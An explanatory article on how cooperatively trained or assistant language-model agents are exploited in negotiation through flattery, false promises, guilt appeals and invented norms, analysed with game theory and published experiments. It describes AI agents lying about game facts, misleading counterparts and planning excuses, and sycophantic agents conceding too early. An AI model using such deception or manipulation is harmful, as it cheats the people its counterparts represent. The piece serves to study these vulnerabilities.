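# How cooperatively trained language-model agents are exploited through persuasion and manipulative messages

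## What does it mean to exploit a cooperative agent with words?

A language-model agent combines a large language model with software that lets it act in the world. This software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*, assembles the model's instructions, runs its tools and feeds the results back. Such agents are starting to control purchasing budgets, approve refunds and share their users' calendars, and the requests they receive increasingly come from other agents. Many developers want their agents to deal fairly, but to do so an agent has to trust some of what the other side writes, and an opponent can exploit that trust for money.

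Suppose the owner of a workshop asks an agent to sell a used lathe and to treat buyers decently. The owner would rather keep the lathe than take less than $900. The buyer's agent may pay up to $1,300. The seller's agent asks for $1,100. The buyer's agent replies that it has rarely dealt with such a considerate seller. It says that its client is a training school whose apprentices will lose their places without a lathe, that the marketplace expects sellers to give schools a discount, and that the school will buy three more lathes at full price next month. The seller's agent agrees to $850. The school, the discount rule and the future order do not exist, and the owner is $50 worse off than if the agent had refused the deal.

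### Mixed motives and cheap talk

Any price between $900 and $1,300 would have left both sides better off, but within that range every dollar one side gained came from the other. This is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties gain by cooperating but each can gain more at the other's expense. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a version in which two people, Susan and Roberto, choose how hard to work on a joint venture. Each cell shows Susan's payoff, then Roberto's.

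| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 8 by slacking and 7 by working. If Roberto slacks, she gets 6 by slacking and 5 by working. She does better by slacking either way, and so does he, so two self-interested players end up with 6 each when they could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma because exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Ordinary trade can have the same order of payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people who each own a cap and prefer the other's. If your own cap is worth 1 to you and the other is worth 2, swapping gives you 2, keeping yours gives you 1, giving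 yours away for nothing gives you 0, and keeping yours while taking the other gives you 3.

Exploitation, in these terms, is the outcome in the table where one side gains 8 from the other's cooperation, while the cooperator gets 5, less than the 6 it could have had by protecting itself. When the same players meet repeatedly, one remedy is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not.

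Now suppose Susan tells Roberto, before they choose, that she will put in high effort. Her message is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. They propose two tests for whether to believe such a message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to act on it. Susan's promise fails both tests, because she would like Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she gains nothing by keeping her word. A purely selfish Roberto would slack even if he believed her, so nothing she says can change his choice in this game.

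A cooperative Roberto can be exploited with words. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments often behave as if each wants to cooperate provided the other does. If Roberto is like this, believing Susan changes what he does, and a lie that moves him from low effort to high raises her payoff from 6 to 8. The lie works because of the same disposition that lets two such players get 7 each.

An agent that ignores every message is safe from lies, but it also loses what an honest partner could have told it. An honest partner is a counterpart whose statements are true and whose requests deserve an answer on their merits. In game theory, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener treats every message as noise, but it is often wasteful. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant would be miserable in a post that did not suit her, so she has no reason to misstate her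 ability, and an employer who refuses to listen makes worse hires. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states more generally that talk can carry information where the preferences of speaker and listener partly align. Mixed-motive games meet this condition.

### Where a model's cooperativeness comes from

One source is the training reward. A developer can train a model on a score that counts other parties' gains or the fairness of the outcome, and strictly speaking, a cooperatively trained agent is a model trained in this way. The simplest scheme is sum-of-rewards training, in which each agent's reward is the total payoff of all the agents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train small language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In the table above, adding the payoffs in each cell gives 14 when both agents work hard, 13 when one does and 12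 when neither does. Under this reward, high effort scores better whatever the partner chooses, so the agent has no reason to stop cooperating with someone who never reciprocates.

Cooperation can also come from a prompt instructing an otherwise unmodified model to be fair or to repay like with like. Piche and colleagues tried this too, using prompts that described strategies close to tit-for-tat (begin by cooperating, then copy the other side's last move). The prompted model followed these strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in two harder games about dividing goods. Such an instruction does not change the model's parameters. The model reads it as text alongside the opponent's messages, which are also text.

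In most of the evidence, the agents' cooperativeness comes from the general training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. These models tend to bargain generously without being asked to. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) provides one sign of this. In its tournament, language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies, and they were nice (they did not defect first), provocable (they retaliated against defection) and generous (they forgave). In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and models negotiate privately during a game of conquest. The models accepted deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the humans, and were more reliable partners afterwards.

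Being provocable protects an agent against visible defection, but it helps less when the opponent's words misdescribe the situation. Piche and colleagues judged one ordinary assistant model, GPT-OSS-120B running with little reasoning, to be "too cooperative", because an opponent trained against it learned to take advantage of it in Trust-and-Split, a coin-dividing game with a message channel. Findings about ordinary assistants show how far general training inclines a model to yield. Far fewer experiments test whether a model trained on joint welfare would yield more or less.

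### Four tactics

A concession is anything of value that an agent gives up in response to the other side, whether money, items or points. The buyer's agent in the lathe story won its concession with four tactics that recur across the experiments:

- Flattery is praise delivered as part of a request. "You are the fairest seller I have dealt with, so I know you will see that $850 is right."
- A false promise offers a future benefit that the speaker does not intend to deliver. "Take $850 today and we will buy three more at full price next month."
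- A guilt appeal presents refusal as a wrong done to someone. "If you hold out for $1,100, these apprentices lose their places because of you."
- An invented norm is a rule, custom or policy that does not exist, or a real one misstated. "Sellers on this marketplace must accept the first offer from a school."

Researchers use various names for these tactics. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how agents sway one another, lists flattery as "liking" and has separate entries for presenting a request as common practice and for claiming the backing of higher-level rules. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes "procedural manipulation", which means misstating the terms of the listener's decision so that the desired answer has to meet a lower standard, as an invented norm often does. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language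 Models* (2025) draws on human psychology to explain why flattery works, saying that compliments create a false sense of competence and lower the target's critical defences. That is a claim about people, and a model may respond to flattery for a quite different reason, such as having learned from its training text that warm messages tend to get warm replies.

### Persuasion, manipulation and plain greed

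A message can win a concession through rational persuasion or through manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by how they influence the target. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases. Deception is a type of manipulation, but coercion is a separate category because it forcibly narrows the target's choices.

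Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A popular version of the first view defines manipulation as hidden influence, but this definition doesn't easily cover guilt trips and nagging, which are hard for the target to miss. For agents that bargain, the most practical definition combines trickery and pressure, on which a message is manipulative if it seeks a concession through falsehood or through pressure unrelated to the merits of the request.

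On that definition, wording alone does not determine whether a message is exploitative. If the marketplace does require a discount for schools, citing the rule is legitimate. *Inter-Agent Influence* accordingly excludes plain factual argument, accurate citation of rules and ordinary politeness from its list of persuasion tactics. Similarly, if the apprentices exist and the owner has said that helping schools matters, their situation is a valid reason rather than a guilt trip. An agent that rejects every mention of rules or hardship will therefore treat some honest partners unfairly. For this reason, careful studies measure how readily an agent yields overall and, separately, how well it tells justified requests from unjustified ones.

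There is also a way to exploit a cooperative agent that involves no persuasion whatever. A greedy agent pursues only its own payoff, whether or not it lies, and against an unconditional cooperator it need not say anything. Piche and colleagues built a game called Split No-Comm in which two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player knows what the items are worth to both, each submits a claim, and the game shares out contested items in proportion to the claims. A scripted cooperator that yielded the items its partner valued more earned 68.3 points a round against a scripted opponent that always claimed everything, while the opponent earned 141.7. Had the cooperator been just as greedy, each would have earned 82.5. That is exploitation by the strict definition, and no one was talked into it. (The players here were fixed rules and not language models.)

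When an agent loses to an opponent that can send it messages, the loss alone does not show that the messages caused it. A controlled test would have the same opponent make the same offers with its messages removed or replaced by neutral ones, but many experiments do not include that comparison.

### Measuring the loss

The crudest measure of exploitation is the share of its money that an agent gives away. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one agent $100 with instructions to keep as much of it as it could, and had another agent ask for money on behalf of people in need. The share given away is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't show whether giving was a mistake. The instructions allowed donations that the agent judged reasonable, and the rules barred the asking agent from using threats or deception. The share therefore measures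 how open an agent is to appeals when told to keep its money, which is not quite the same as how susceptible it is to manipulation.

Surplus is more informative. It is what a party gains from a deal compared with having no deal. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) ran a sale of an object that had cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so any deal created a surplus of 20. With GPT-4 as buyer, the average price across several models acting as seller was 41. At that price the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 19, which is a poor bargain for the seller but still slightly better than not selling.

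Comparing the payoff with the payoff from refusing picks out the worse cases. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had two agents split a pool of 100 when each had a private cost of 30. A party's surplus is its share minus its cost,

s = u − c,

and if they fail to agree both get zero. The two surpluses in any deal add up to 100 − 60 = 40. So if one side walks off with a surplus of 50, having taken 80 of the pool, the other has received 20 against a cost of 30 and stands at −10, when saying no would have left it at zero. Any deal that gives one side more than 40 is a mistake for the other, and it takes no judgement about fairness or tone to see it. The lathe sale fails this test too: the seller's surplus was −$50 and the buyer's $450.

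Researchers need to look at the messages as well as measure outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the target worse off. In their experiments with 10,101 human participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The same caution applies when the target is an agent, since even flattery that fills a transcript may not have harmed anyone.

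### Training terms

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can accidentally change how the model bargains. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never had to decline a request. When the fine-tuned model later held the $100 itself, it gave away 84% on average, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

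In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct behaviour in advance. In bargaining experiments, the reward can be the agent's own payoff from the game or, in sum-of-rewards training, the sum of all players' payoffs.

Self-play is reinforcement learning against a copy of the agent being trained. An agent that plays against only its latest copy may end up weak against other styles of play, so Piche and colleagues drew some opponents from a store of earlier versions.

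Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For example, the better response might politely refuse an invented discount rule while the worse one accepts it. The choice of pairs determines what the model learns, so if every preferred response is a refusal, the model may just learn to refuse.

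Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Sadab and colleagues distilled two models that had never lost the money game into a student with four billion parameters, and the share it gave away fell from 95% to 1%. Its training examples were all refusals, so the 1% could reflect good judgement or just a habit of refusing.

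## Why does training for cooperation leave an agent open to exploitation?

An agent whose reward is r₁ + r₂, its own payoff plus its partner's, scores the same however the two divide a sum of money. If it hands over an amount t, its reward becomes (r₁ − t) + (r₂ + t), and the t cancels. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour only where one action scores better than another, so training on this reward doesn't teach the agent to resist a pure transfer. The agent will probably respond to a bare demand for money much as it did before this training, when it was usually an assistant that tended to agree to requests.

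In the lathe sale, a price of $1,100 would have given each side a surplus of $200, or $400 in all. At $850 the owner loses $50 and the buyer gains $450, which also adds up to $400, while refusing to sell adds up to zero. An agent trained to maximize the combined surplus would rate the loss-making sale as highly as the fair one, and both far above refusing, even though refusing is the owner's only protection against a buyer who won't pay $900.

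The owner of the lathe receives only one of the two payoffs, so a dollar that moves to the other side is a loss to that owner, even if the agent is doing exactly what its developer asked. Doing what the developer asked is a fair defense where one owner holds both sides, as with two robots in the same warehouse, because moving a dollar between them harms nobody.

An obvious fix is to discount the partner's payoff, making the reward r₁ + λr₂ with λ between 0 and 1. Handing over t now lowers the agent's reward by (1 − λ)t, so training discourages plain giveaways. With λ = 0.5, the sale at $1,100 scores 200 + 100 = 300 and the sale at $850 scores −50 + 225 = 175. The agent would now hold out for $1,100, but it would still take $850 if it thought the alternative was no deal, because no deal scores 0.

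### Taking the partner's word for what things are worth

Transferring money between two agents doesn't change their combined total, because a dollar counts the same for either one, but transferring goods often does. To get the highest total, a cooperative agent has to give each item to whoever values it more, and usually only the partner knows how much the partner values it.

Suppose an item is worth 4 to the agent and 1 to its partner, but the partner says it is worth 6. The agent hands it over, expecting a total payoff of 6, and the true total is 1. The partner has gained 1 and the agent has lost 4. Since lying carries no penalty, a greedy partner should lie this way about every item that has any value. If the agent discounts the partner's payoff, the partner only needs to tell a bigger lie. With a weight of λ = 0.5 on that payoff, the agent keeps the item unless the partner reports more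 than 8, so the partner reports 9.

Economists usually deal with this by charging people for their claims, as an auction does when the highest bidder has to pay. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller each have private valuations, no voluntary scheme that makes honesty the best strategy can guarantee efficient trade in general, as Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen note in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026).

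Misreporting, unlike a plain transfer, lowers the total. When the partner's lie succeeds, the total falls from 4 to 1, so an agent trained on the total loses reward by believing the lie. The agent could in principle learn from that loss, but only if someone lies to it during training.

### A fairness reward and a false claim of hardship

A developer might reward fairness instead of the total. The standard formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people in experiments share money in some settings and behave selfishly in others. For two parties i and j with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of party i is

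Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The α term is the discomfort of having less than the other party, and the β term is the discomfort of having more. With more than two parties, each term is an average over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α, since people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They rule out β = 1 because someone with that value would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

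*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) turned this formula into a reward for reinforcement-learning agents and extended it to games with many steps. The agents were not language models, but the same reward could be used to train one.

A false claim of hardship increases the β term in the agent's estimate of its utility. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), which applies the formula to a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee, calls the weight β "guilt". Suppose an agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 holds $100, and so does the other party. If the agent keeps everything, its utility is 100. The other party then writes that it has nothing. If the agent believes this, it thinks keeping its money would leave it $100 ahead, with a guilt term of 60 and a utility of only 40. It expects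 that giving the other party $50 would leave both with $50, for a utility of 50, so it gives the $50. The agent actually ends up with $50 and the other party with $150, so the agent's true utility is 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −30.

How strongly the agent reacts depends on β. Each dollar it gives while it believes itself ahead costs it $1 and closes the gap by $2, so its utility changes by 2β − 1. The agent therefore gains from giving only when β is above one half. At exactly one half, as Fehr and Schmidt note, it is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it away. An agent with a smaller β would keep its cash whatever hardship it read about, but it might still give up goods. If it believes the partner's claim that an item worth 1 to the agent is worth v to the partner, giving the item away changes the agent's utility by β(1 + v) − 1. For v = 10, this is positive for any β above about 0.09.

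The α term gives a fairness-trained agent some protection that a sum-of-rewards agent lacks. Suppose a proposer offers it 25 out of a surplus of 100, and refusing leaves both with nothing. With α = 0.8, accepting gives 25 − 0.8 × (75 − 25) = −15, so the agent refuses. Fehr and Schmidt report that people often reject low offers too. They also show that in some group projects a single selfish player can lead all the others to contribute nothing, even if the others care a good deal about equity. Such a group cooperates badly, but the selfish player can't profit from the others' contributions.

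A proposer can get around this protection by lying. If it says the surplus is only 50, an offer of 25 looks like an equal split and the agent accepts it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula needs both parties' true payoffs, and they note that in all the experiments they consider, everyone knew how everyone's choices determined the monetary payoffs. An agent reading an opponent's message about its client's finances lacks this knowledge. Openly greedy offers therefore work better against a sum-of-rewards agent, while a fairness-trained agent is more exposed to false statements about who has what.

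### Training partners that never lie

Game theory doesn't predict that listeners will fall for lies. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender whose message affects what a receiver does, when the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. Messages carry more information when the two parties' preferences are closer.

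Suppose a partner's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent wants to give exactly what the partner needs, and the partner always wants 0.1 more than that. Exact figures are useless because the partner would inflate them and the agent would learn to mark them down. The partner can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "my need is below 0.3" or "my need is above 0.3". The agent replies with 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A partner whose need is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both replies, so nobody gains by switching messages. If the partner wanted at least 0.25 more than its need, the agent could learn nothing from any message.

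The agent in this example isn't fooled, because it knows how far the partner's interests differ from its own. An agent that assumed their interests matched would accept the partner's exact figures, and the partner would collect an extra 0.1 every time. The theory therefore explains exploitation by the agent's expectations rather than its generosity, and training shapes those expectations.

In sum-of-rewards self-play, both copies earn the same r₁ + r₂, so their interests coincide completely. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, Wolitzky shows that with common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. A copy that overstated its need would lower their shared reward, so training removes such lies. Believing every message is then the correct policy, and the agent never trains with a partner it should distrust. Wolitzky also notes that when interests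 are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives the players the payoffs they would get if the messages were noise.

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports this account with an experiment on small neural-network agents, which exchanged learned signals while covering an area or planning paths. Five agents shared a team goal and sent truthful messages. A sixth pursued its own goal and learned to send false messages about what it had covered. A later paper, *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), cites the result as showing that such messages impair the cooperative team's performance. When the five agents in the 2020 experiment continued training alongside the self-interested agent, they learned to counter it. Its messages then did not reduce their performance, and the self-interested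 agent did significantly worse.

That is encouraging because it suggests that the gullibility comes from the choice of training partners and that different partners can remove it. But the messages were learned numerical signals in navigation tasks. A language model can say something false in far more ways, and an agent that has learned to discount one liar's habits may still be deceived by another.

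### Trust-and-Split

The closest test with language models comes from Trust-and-Split, a coin-dividing game that Piche and colleagues built. In each round, two agents divide 10 coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ, so one beats the other. The agent with the winning hand, called the upper hand, values each coin at 10 points, while the other values each coin at 1. An agent that sees only its own hand, say rock, doesn't know whether it has the upper hand, because the other agent could hold either scissors or paper.

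Each agent then sends one message, and the agents alternate who goes first each round. After the messages, both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, the proportional rule from Split No-Comm applies, so two claims of 10 give 5 coins each. The game then reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

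Two honest cooperators would tell each other their hands and let the agent with the upper hand take all 10 coins. That agent earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each has the upper hand half the time, so each averages 50. Two greedy agents always claim all 10 coins, so they get 5 each. Those 5 coins are worth 50 to the agent with the upper hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Suppose a truthful cooperator meets a greedy agent. When the cooperator has the upper hand, it claims 10 coins, gets 5 and earns 50, while the greedy agent earns 5. When the cooperator has the lower hand, it claims nothing and the greedy agent earns 100. If the greedy agent also lies about who values the coins more, and the cooperator believes it every time, the cooperator never claims anything. The figures below follow from the rules and these fixed strategies, not from measurements of any model.

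| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest cooperators | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| Truthful cooperator and greedy agent | 25 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Cooperator that believes every lie and greedy liar | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Lying gains the greedy agent only 2.5 points a round, because it was already claiming everything, but the cooperator loses 25 points to the same lie. An opponent with little to gain from lying can therefore still do a great deal of damage, so we can't judge how dangerous a message is by how much its sender gains.

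Training against a liar would teach a sum-of-rewards agent to doubt it, because believing the lies cuts the total from 77.5 to 55. Against an openly greedy agent, however, a cooperator with the lower hand maximises its reward within the round by giving in. Claiming nothing gives a total of 100, while claiming all 10 coins gives 5 + 50 = 55. Even if the cooperator discounts its partner's payoff by a factor λ, giving in still scores better whenever λ is above 0.1. Resistance raises the total only if it makes the greedy agent behave better in later rounds, an effect that methods such as Advantage Alignment try to use.

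A fairness reward applied to each round separately would lead an agent to defend itself against greedy partners, but also to ruin the trade with honest ones. An agent with α = 0.8 and the lower hand would score −80 for letting an honest partner take all the coins, and 5 − 0.8 × 45 = −31 for claiming them all itself. The developer could avoid this by applying the formula to the running totals, where the two agents' turns at having the upper hand even out.

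### What the trained models did

Piche and colleagues trained agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. Training on the sum of both agents' rewards produced cooperators that averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost exactly the 50 that the rules allow. Training each agent on its own payoff produced greedy agents that averaged 27.5 with each other. When the two kinds played each other, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. The cooperators could have earned 27.5 by claiming everything, so this is exploitation in the strict sense.

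The role of the messages is less clear. During their training, the greedy agents reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. That makes sense, because messages change nothing between two agents that always claim everything, so the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged lying. If the greedy agents stayed honest with the cooperators, the damage came mainly from their claims. Greedy claims alone would take a perfect cooperator from 50 to 25, about three-quarters of the drop that Piche and colleagues measured.

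That leaves 7.5 points to explain. If the greedy agents always claimed 10 coins, the two averages imply that the cooperator got about 3.4 of the 5 available coins when it had the upper hand, and about 0.5 coins when it had the lower hand and should have taken none. The cooperator would get these amounts if it sometimes misjudged which agent had the upper hand. If it always claimed either everything or nothing, it misjudged roughly 30% of the rounds in which it had the upper hand and 10% of the rounds in which it didn't.

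False messages would cause such mistakes, but so would honest messages phrased in ways the cooperator had never met while talking to copies of itself. Piche and colleagues describe no exchange between a cooperator and a greedy agent that would show which kind of message was responsible. Muqeeth, a co-author, has posted trained Trust-and-Split models on Hugging Face's *LLM Negotiation* page, so another team could replay the pairing and read the messages if the cooperators are among them. The distinction matters because mistakes about the hands account for most of the cooperator's loss. It scored 10 points less than the 27.5 it could have secured, and 7.5 of those points were lost to these mistakes and only 2.5 to greedy claims.

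The fact that these greedy agents were honest is also weak evidence that other opponents would be. When Piche and colleagues trained an opponent against GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary assistant that did respond to messages, the opponent learned to lie.

There is a good reply to the worry about lying in this game. The hands are revealed after each round, and a game lasts ten rounds, so a cooperator deceived in the first round could distrust its partner in the other nine. Some lies are also risky from the start. An agent that speaks second already knows its partner's hand, if the partner was honest, and can name whichever hand beats it. An agent that speaks first has to guess, and may name the very hand that its partner is holding, which the partner will know to be false. (Misstating which hand beats which avoids this risk, and that was the lie the opponent of GPT-OSS-120B found.)

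The rules therefore allow a cooperator to learn to discount a liar's messages, but sum-of-rewards self-play never gives it occasion to. Distrust alone would not protect its coins. Once the agent learns nothing from the messages, it is equally likely to have either hand, and against an opponent that claims all 10 coins, the expected total is 55 whatever the agent claims. On average, claiming coins again only moves value between the players, so the agent's reward gives it no reason to take its share. It needs both a way to detect the lie and a reward that counts its own losses.

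Outside such games, the truth often doesn't come out at all. The owner of the lathe may never learn that there was no school.

### Other cooperative agents among greedy ones

Few other experiments have put a model with prosocial training in front of a greedy opponent. *Social Priors* (2026) comes close. It trained versions of Qwen3-32B to be prosocial or antisocial, then had groups of five agents fish a shared lake, which they could empty by overfishing, for up to twelve months. All-prosocial groups lasted the full year in 6 of 15 runs and survived 9.3 months on average. That was substantially longer than the antisocial groups survived, but five reference agents without the social training kept the lake stable.

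The experimenters then replaced one of the five reference agents with a prosocial or antisocial one. With a prosocial newcomer, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year, and the newcomer's catches closely followed those of its neighbours. An antisocial newcomer kept catching more than the others on average as the fish stock fell. It also planned excuses before fishing, but its advantage came from the fish it took, and it's unclear whether the excuses persuaded anyone. Its neighbours were reference agents, so the result shows that greedy moves work against ordinary models. Nobody seems to have tested an antisocial agent with four prosocially trained neighbours, which would better show whether cooperative training leaves agents open to exploitation.

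Ordinary assistants may be generous for a related reason. Developers commonly finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites earlier findings that this makes models sycophantic, meaning that they match what the other person believes or wants at the expense of accuracy, partly because the people comparing responses favour agreeable ones. It argues that an agent trained to be agreeable has an incentive to concede too early or to accept the other side's framing of a deal. This resembles the problem with r₁ + r₂, since the other party's satisfaction counts in the model's favour, and losses to the model's own side may not count at all. The paper presents sycophancy only as a possible explanation for early concessions, which poor reasoning about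 the game could also produce.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found models that believed misleading messages and still did well. They had ordinary assistant models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. Buyer and seller each sent a message and a price in each round, for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, the deal closed at the midpoint between the two prices. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. A judge model with access to all the facts then rated, from 0 to 4, how honest the informed side had been and how readily the uninformed side had believed it.

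The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller, who could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice, presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.7 for credulity, between weighing claims critically and tending to trust them. Uninformed buyers still got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%, although game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, and the informed agents conceded towards them despite knowing exactly how much room there was to bargain.

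So a somewhat trusting agent doesn't have to lose money if it also asks for a lot. However, neither side in these trials had a cooperative reward, and the uninformed agents knew the range of possible limits for the other side, which capped what a lie about that limit could achieve. The seller of the lathe had no such range to check the buyer's story against, and an agent rewarded for the sum of both sides' rewards would have had no reason to start with a high demand.

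## Which appeals and promises win concessions?

The most direct way to test whether an appeal works is to tell an agent to use it, then compare its results with those of the same agent without the instruction. Researchers have mostly run this test against ordinary assistant models. In one set of experiments they prompted the agents to compromise, but nobody seems to have tried the test on agents trained with a cooperative reward.

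A weakness of the method is that an agent told to beg or act angry may also make different offers, and those offers, rather than the emotional appeal, may explain the better deal.

### Begging and insults

Bianchi and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 with GPT-4 on both sides. Both players had plain instructions, but the second was sometimes also told either to fake desperation and beg or to be cunning and humiliate its opponent. Each of these three pairings played three games 80 times each. The games were the sale game described earlier, an exchange of two kinds of resource, and an extended ultimatum game in which the players had up to eight turns to agree on how to split $100 held by the first player. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

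In the ultimatum game, faking desperation raised the second player's payoff by 20%. Second players with plain instructions never got more than half the money, and begging made getting more than half far more common. Begging works much like a guilt appeal because it makes refusal look cruel.

Insults were riskier. The insulting player got the larger share in 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as with plain instructions, because some games ended with no deal and paid it nothing.

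The insults may not be what won those larger shares. In one game, the first player offered an even split, and the insulting player called this "barely an improvement", demanded at least $70, and eventually got $65. Bianchi and colleagues found that in the sale game, GPT-4 tended to make counteroffers halfway between the last two proposals, and that higher opening prices went with higher final prices (a rank correlation of 0.72). An agent with that habit would respond to a demand for $70 by moving from $50 to $60, whether or not the demand came with an insult. The insult experiment did not include a player that made the same demands in neutral language.

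The first player was not exploited in the strict sense, because even if it kept only $35 of the $100, it was $35 better off than with no deal.

### Angry, fearful and happy buyers

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested a wider range of emotions. The study had buyer and seller agents haggle over 350 real products, from groceries to houses, and gave each agent one of five emotions or none. Both agents ran on the same model, and the study covered five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal. A sensible buyer would therefore close at most 50% of all negotiations.

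The last column below multiplies the first two, counting a failed negotiation as no saving.

| Buyer's emotion | Deals closed | Average discount when a deal closed | Average discount over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

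Fearful buyers got the biggest discounts, but they closed so few deals that the discounts may only mean they bought when the price was very good. Happy buyers saved about twice as much overall as buyers with no emotion, mostly because they agreed to deals more often.

Sellers seemed to respond to anger, cutting their prices nearly three times as steeply per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. But the angry buyers rejected the lower prices too, and 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection.

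These figures reflect the emotional agent's own behavior at least as much as its opponent's response. Luca and colleagues paired each emotion with a line of bargaining advice, such as to respond firmly (anger) or to avoid risky concessions (fear). Deal rates were similar when they repeated the experiment with only the emotion's name, so the advice was not the main cause. But a buyer told only that it is angry may still bid lower and walk away sooner.

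*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared buyers that had one fixed emotion with buyers that had none, using 20 sales from a set of classified-ad negotiations. The seller had no emotional instructions. The results differed greatly by the seller's model. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini-2.5-Pro hardly reacted to any emotion. Twenty sales are too few to settle which emotions work on which model, but the pattern makes it unlikely that any one emotional appeal works on every agent. It also means that GPT-4's susceptibility to begging in 2024 is poor evidence about current models.

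### Lies about costs

If appeals to sympathy fail, a seller can claim that its goods cost more than they did. In the grocery trials run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the better-informed agents misled the others but still did worse. Buyers got 58% to 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits and so had the chance to mislead, compared with 50% to 56% when both sides knew everything.

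At one point Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that credulous agents conceded because the other side deceived them, but the prices they report moved in the opposite direction. These prices don't isolate the effect of lying, however, because hiding one side's limit also changes that side's opening offer.

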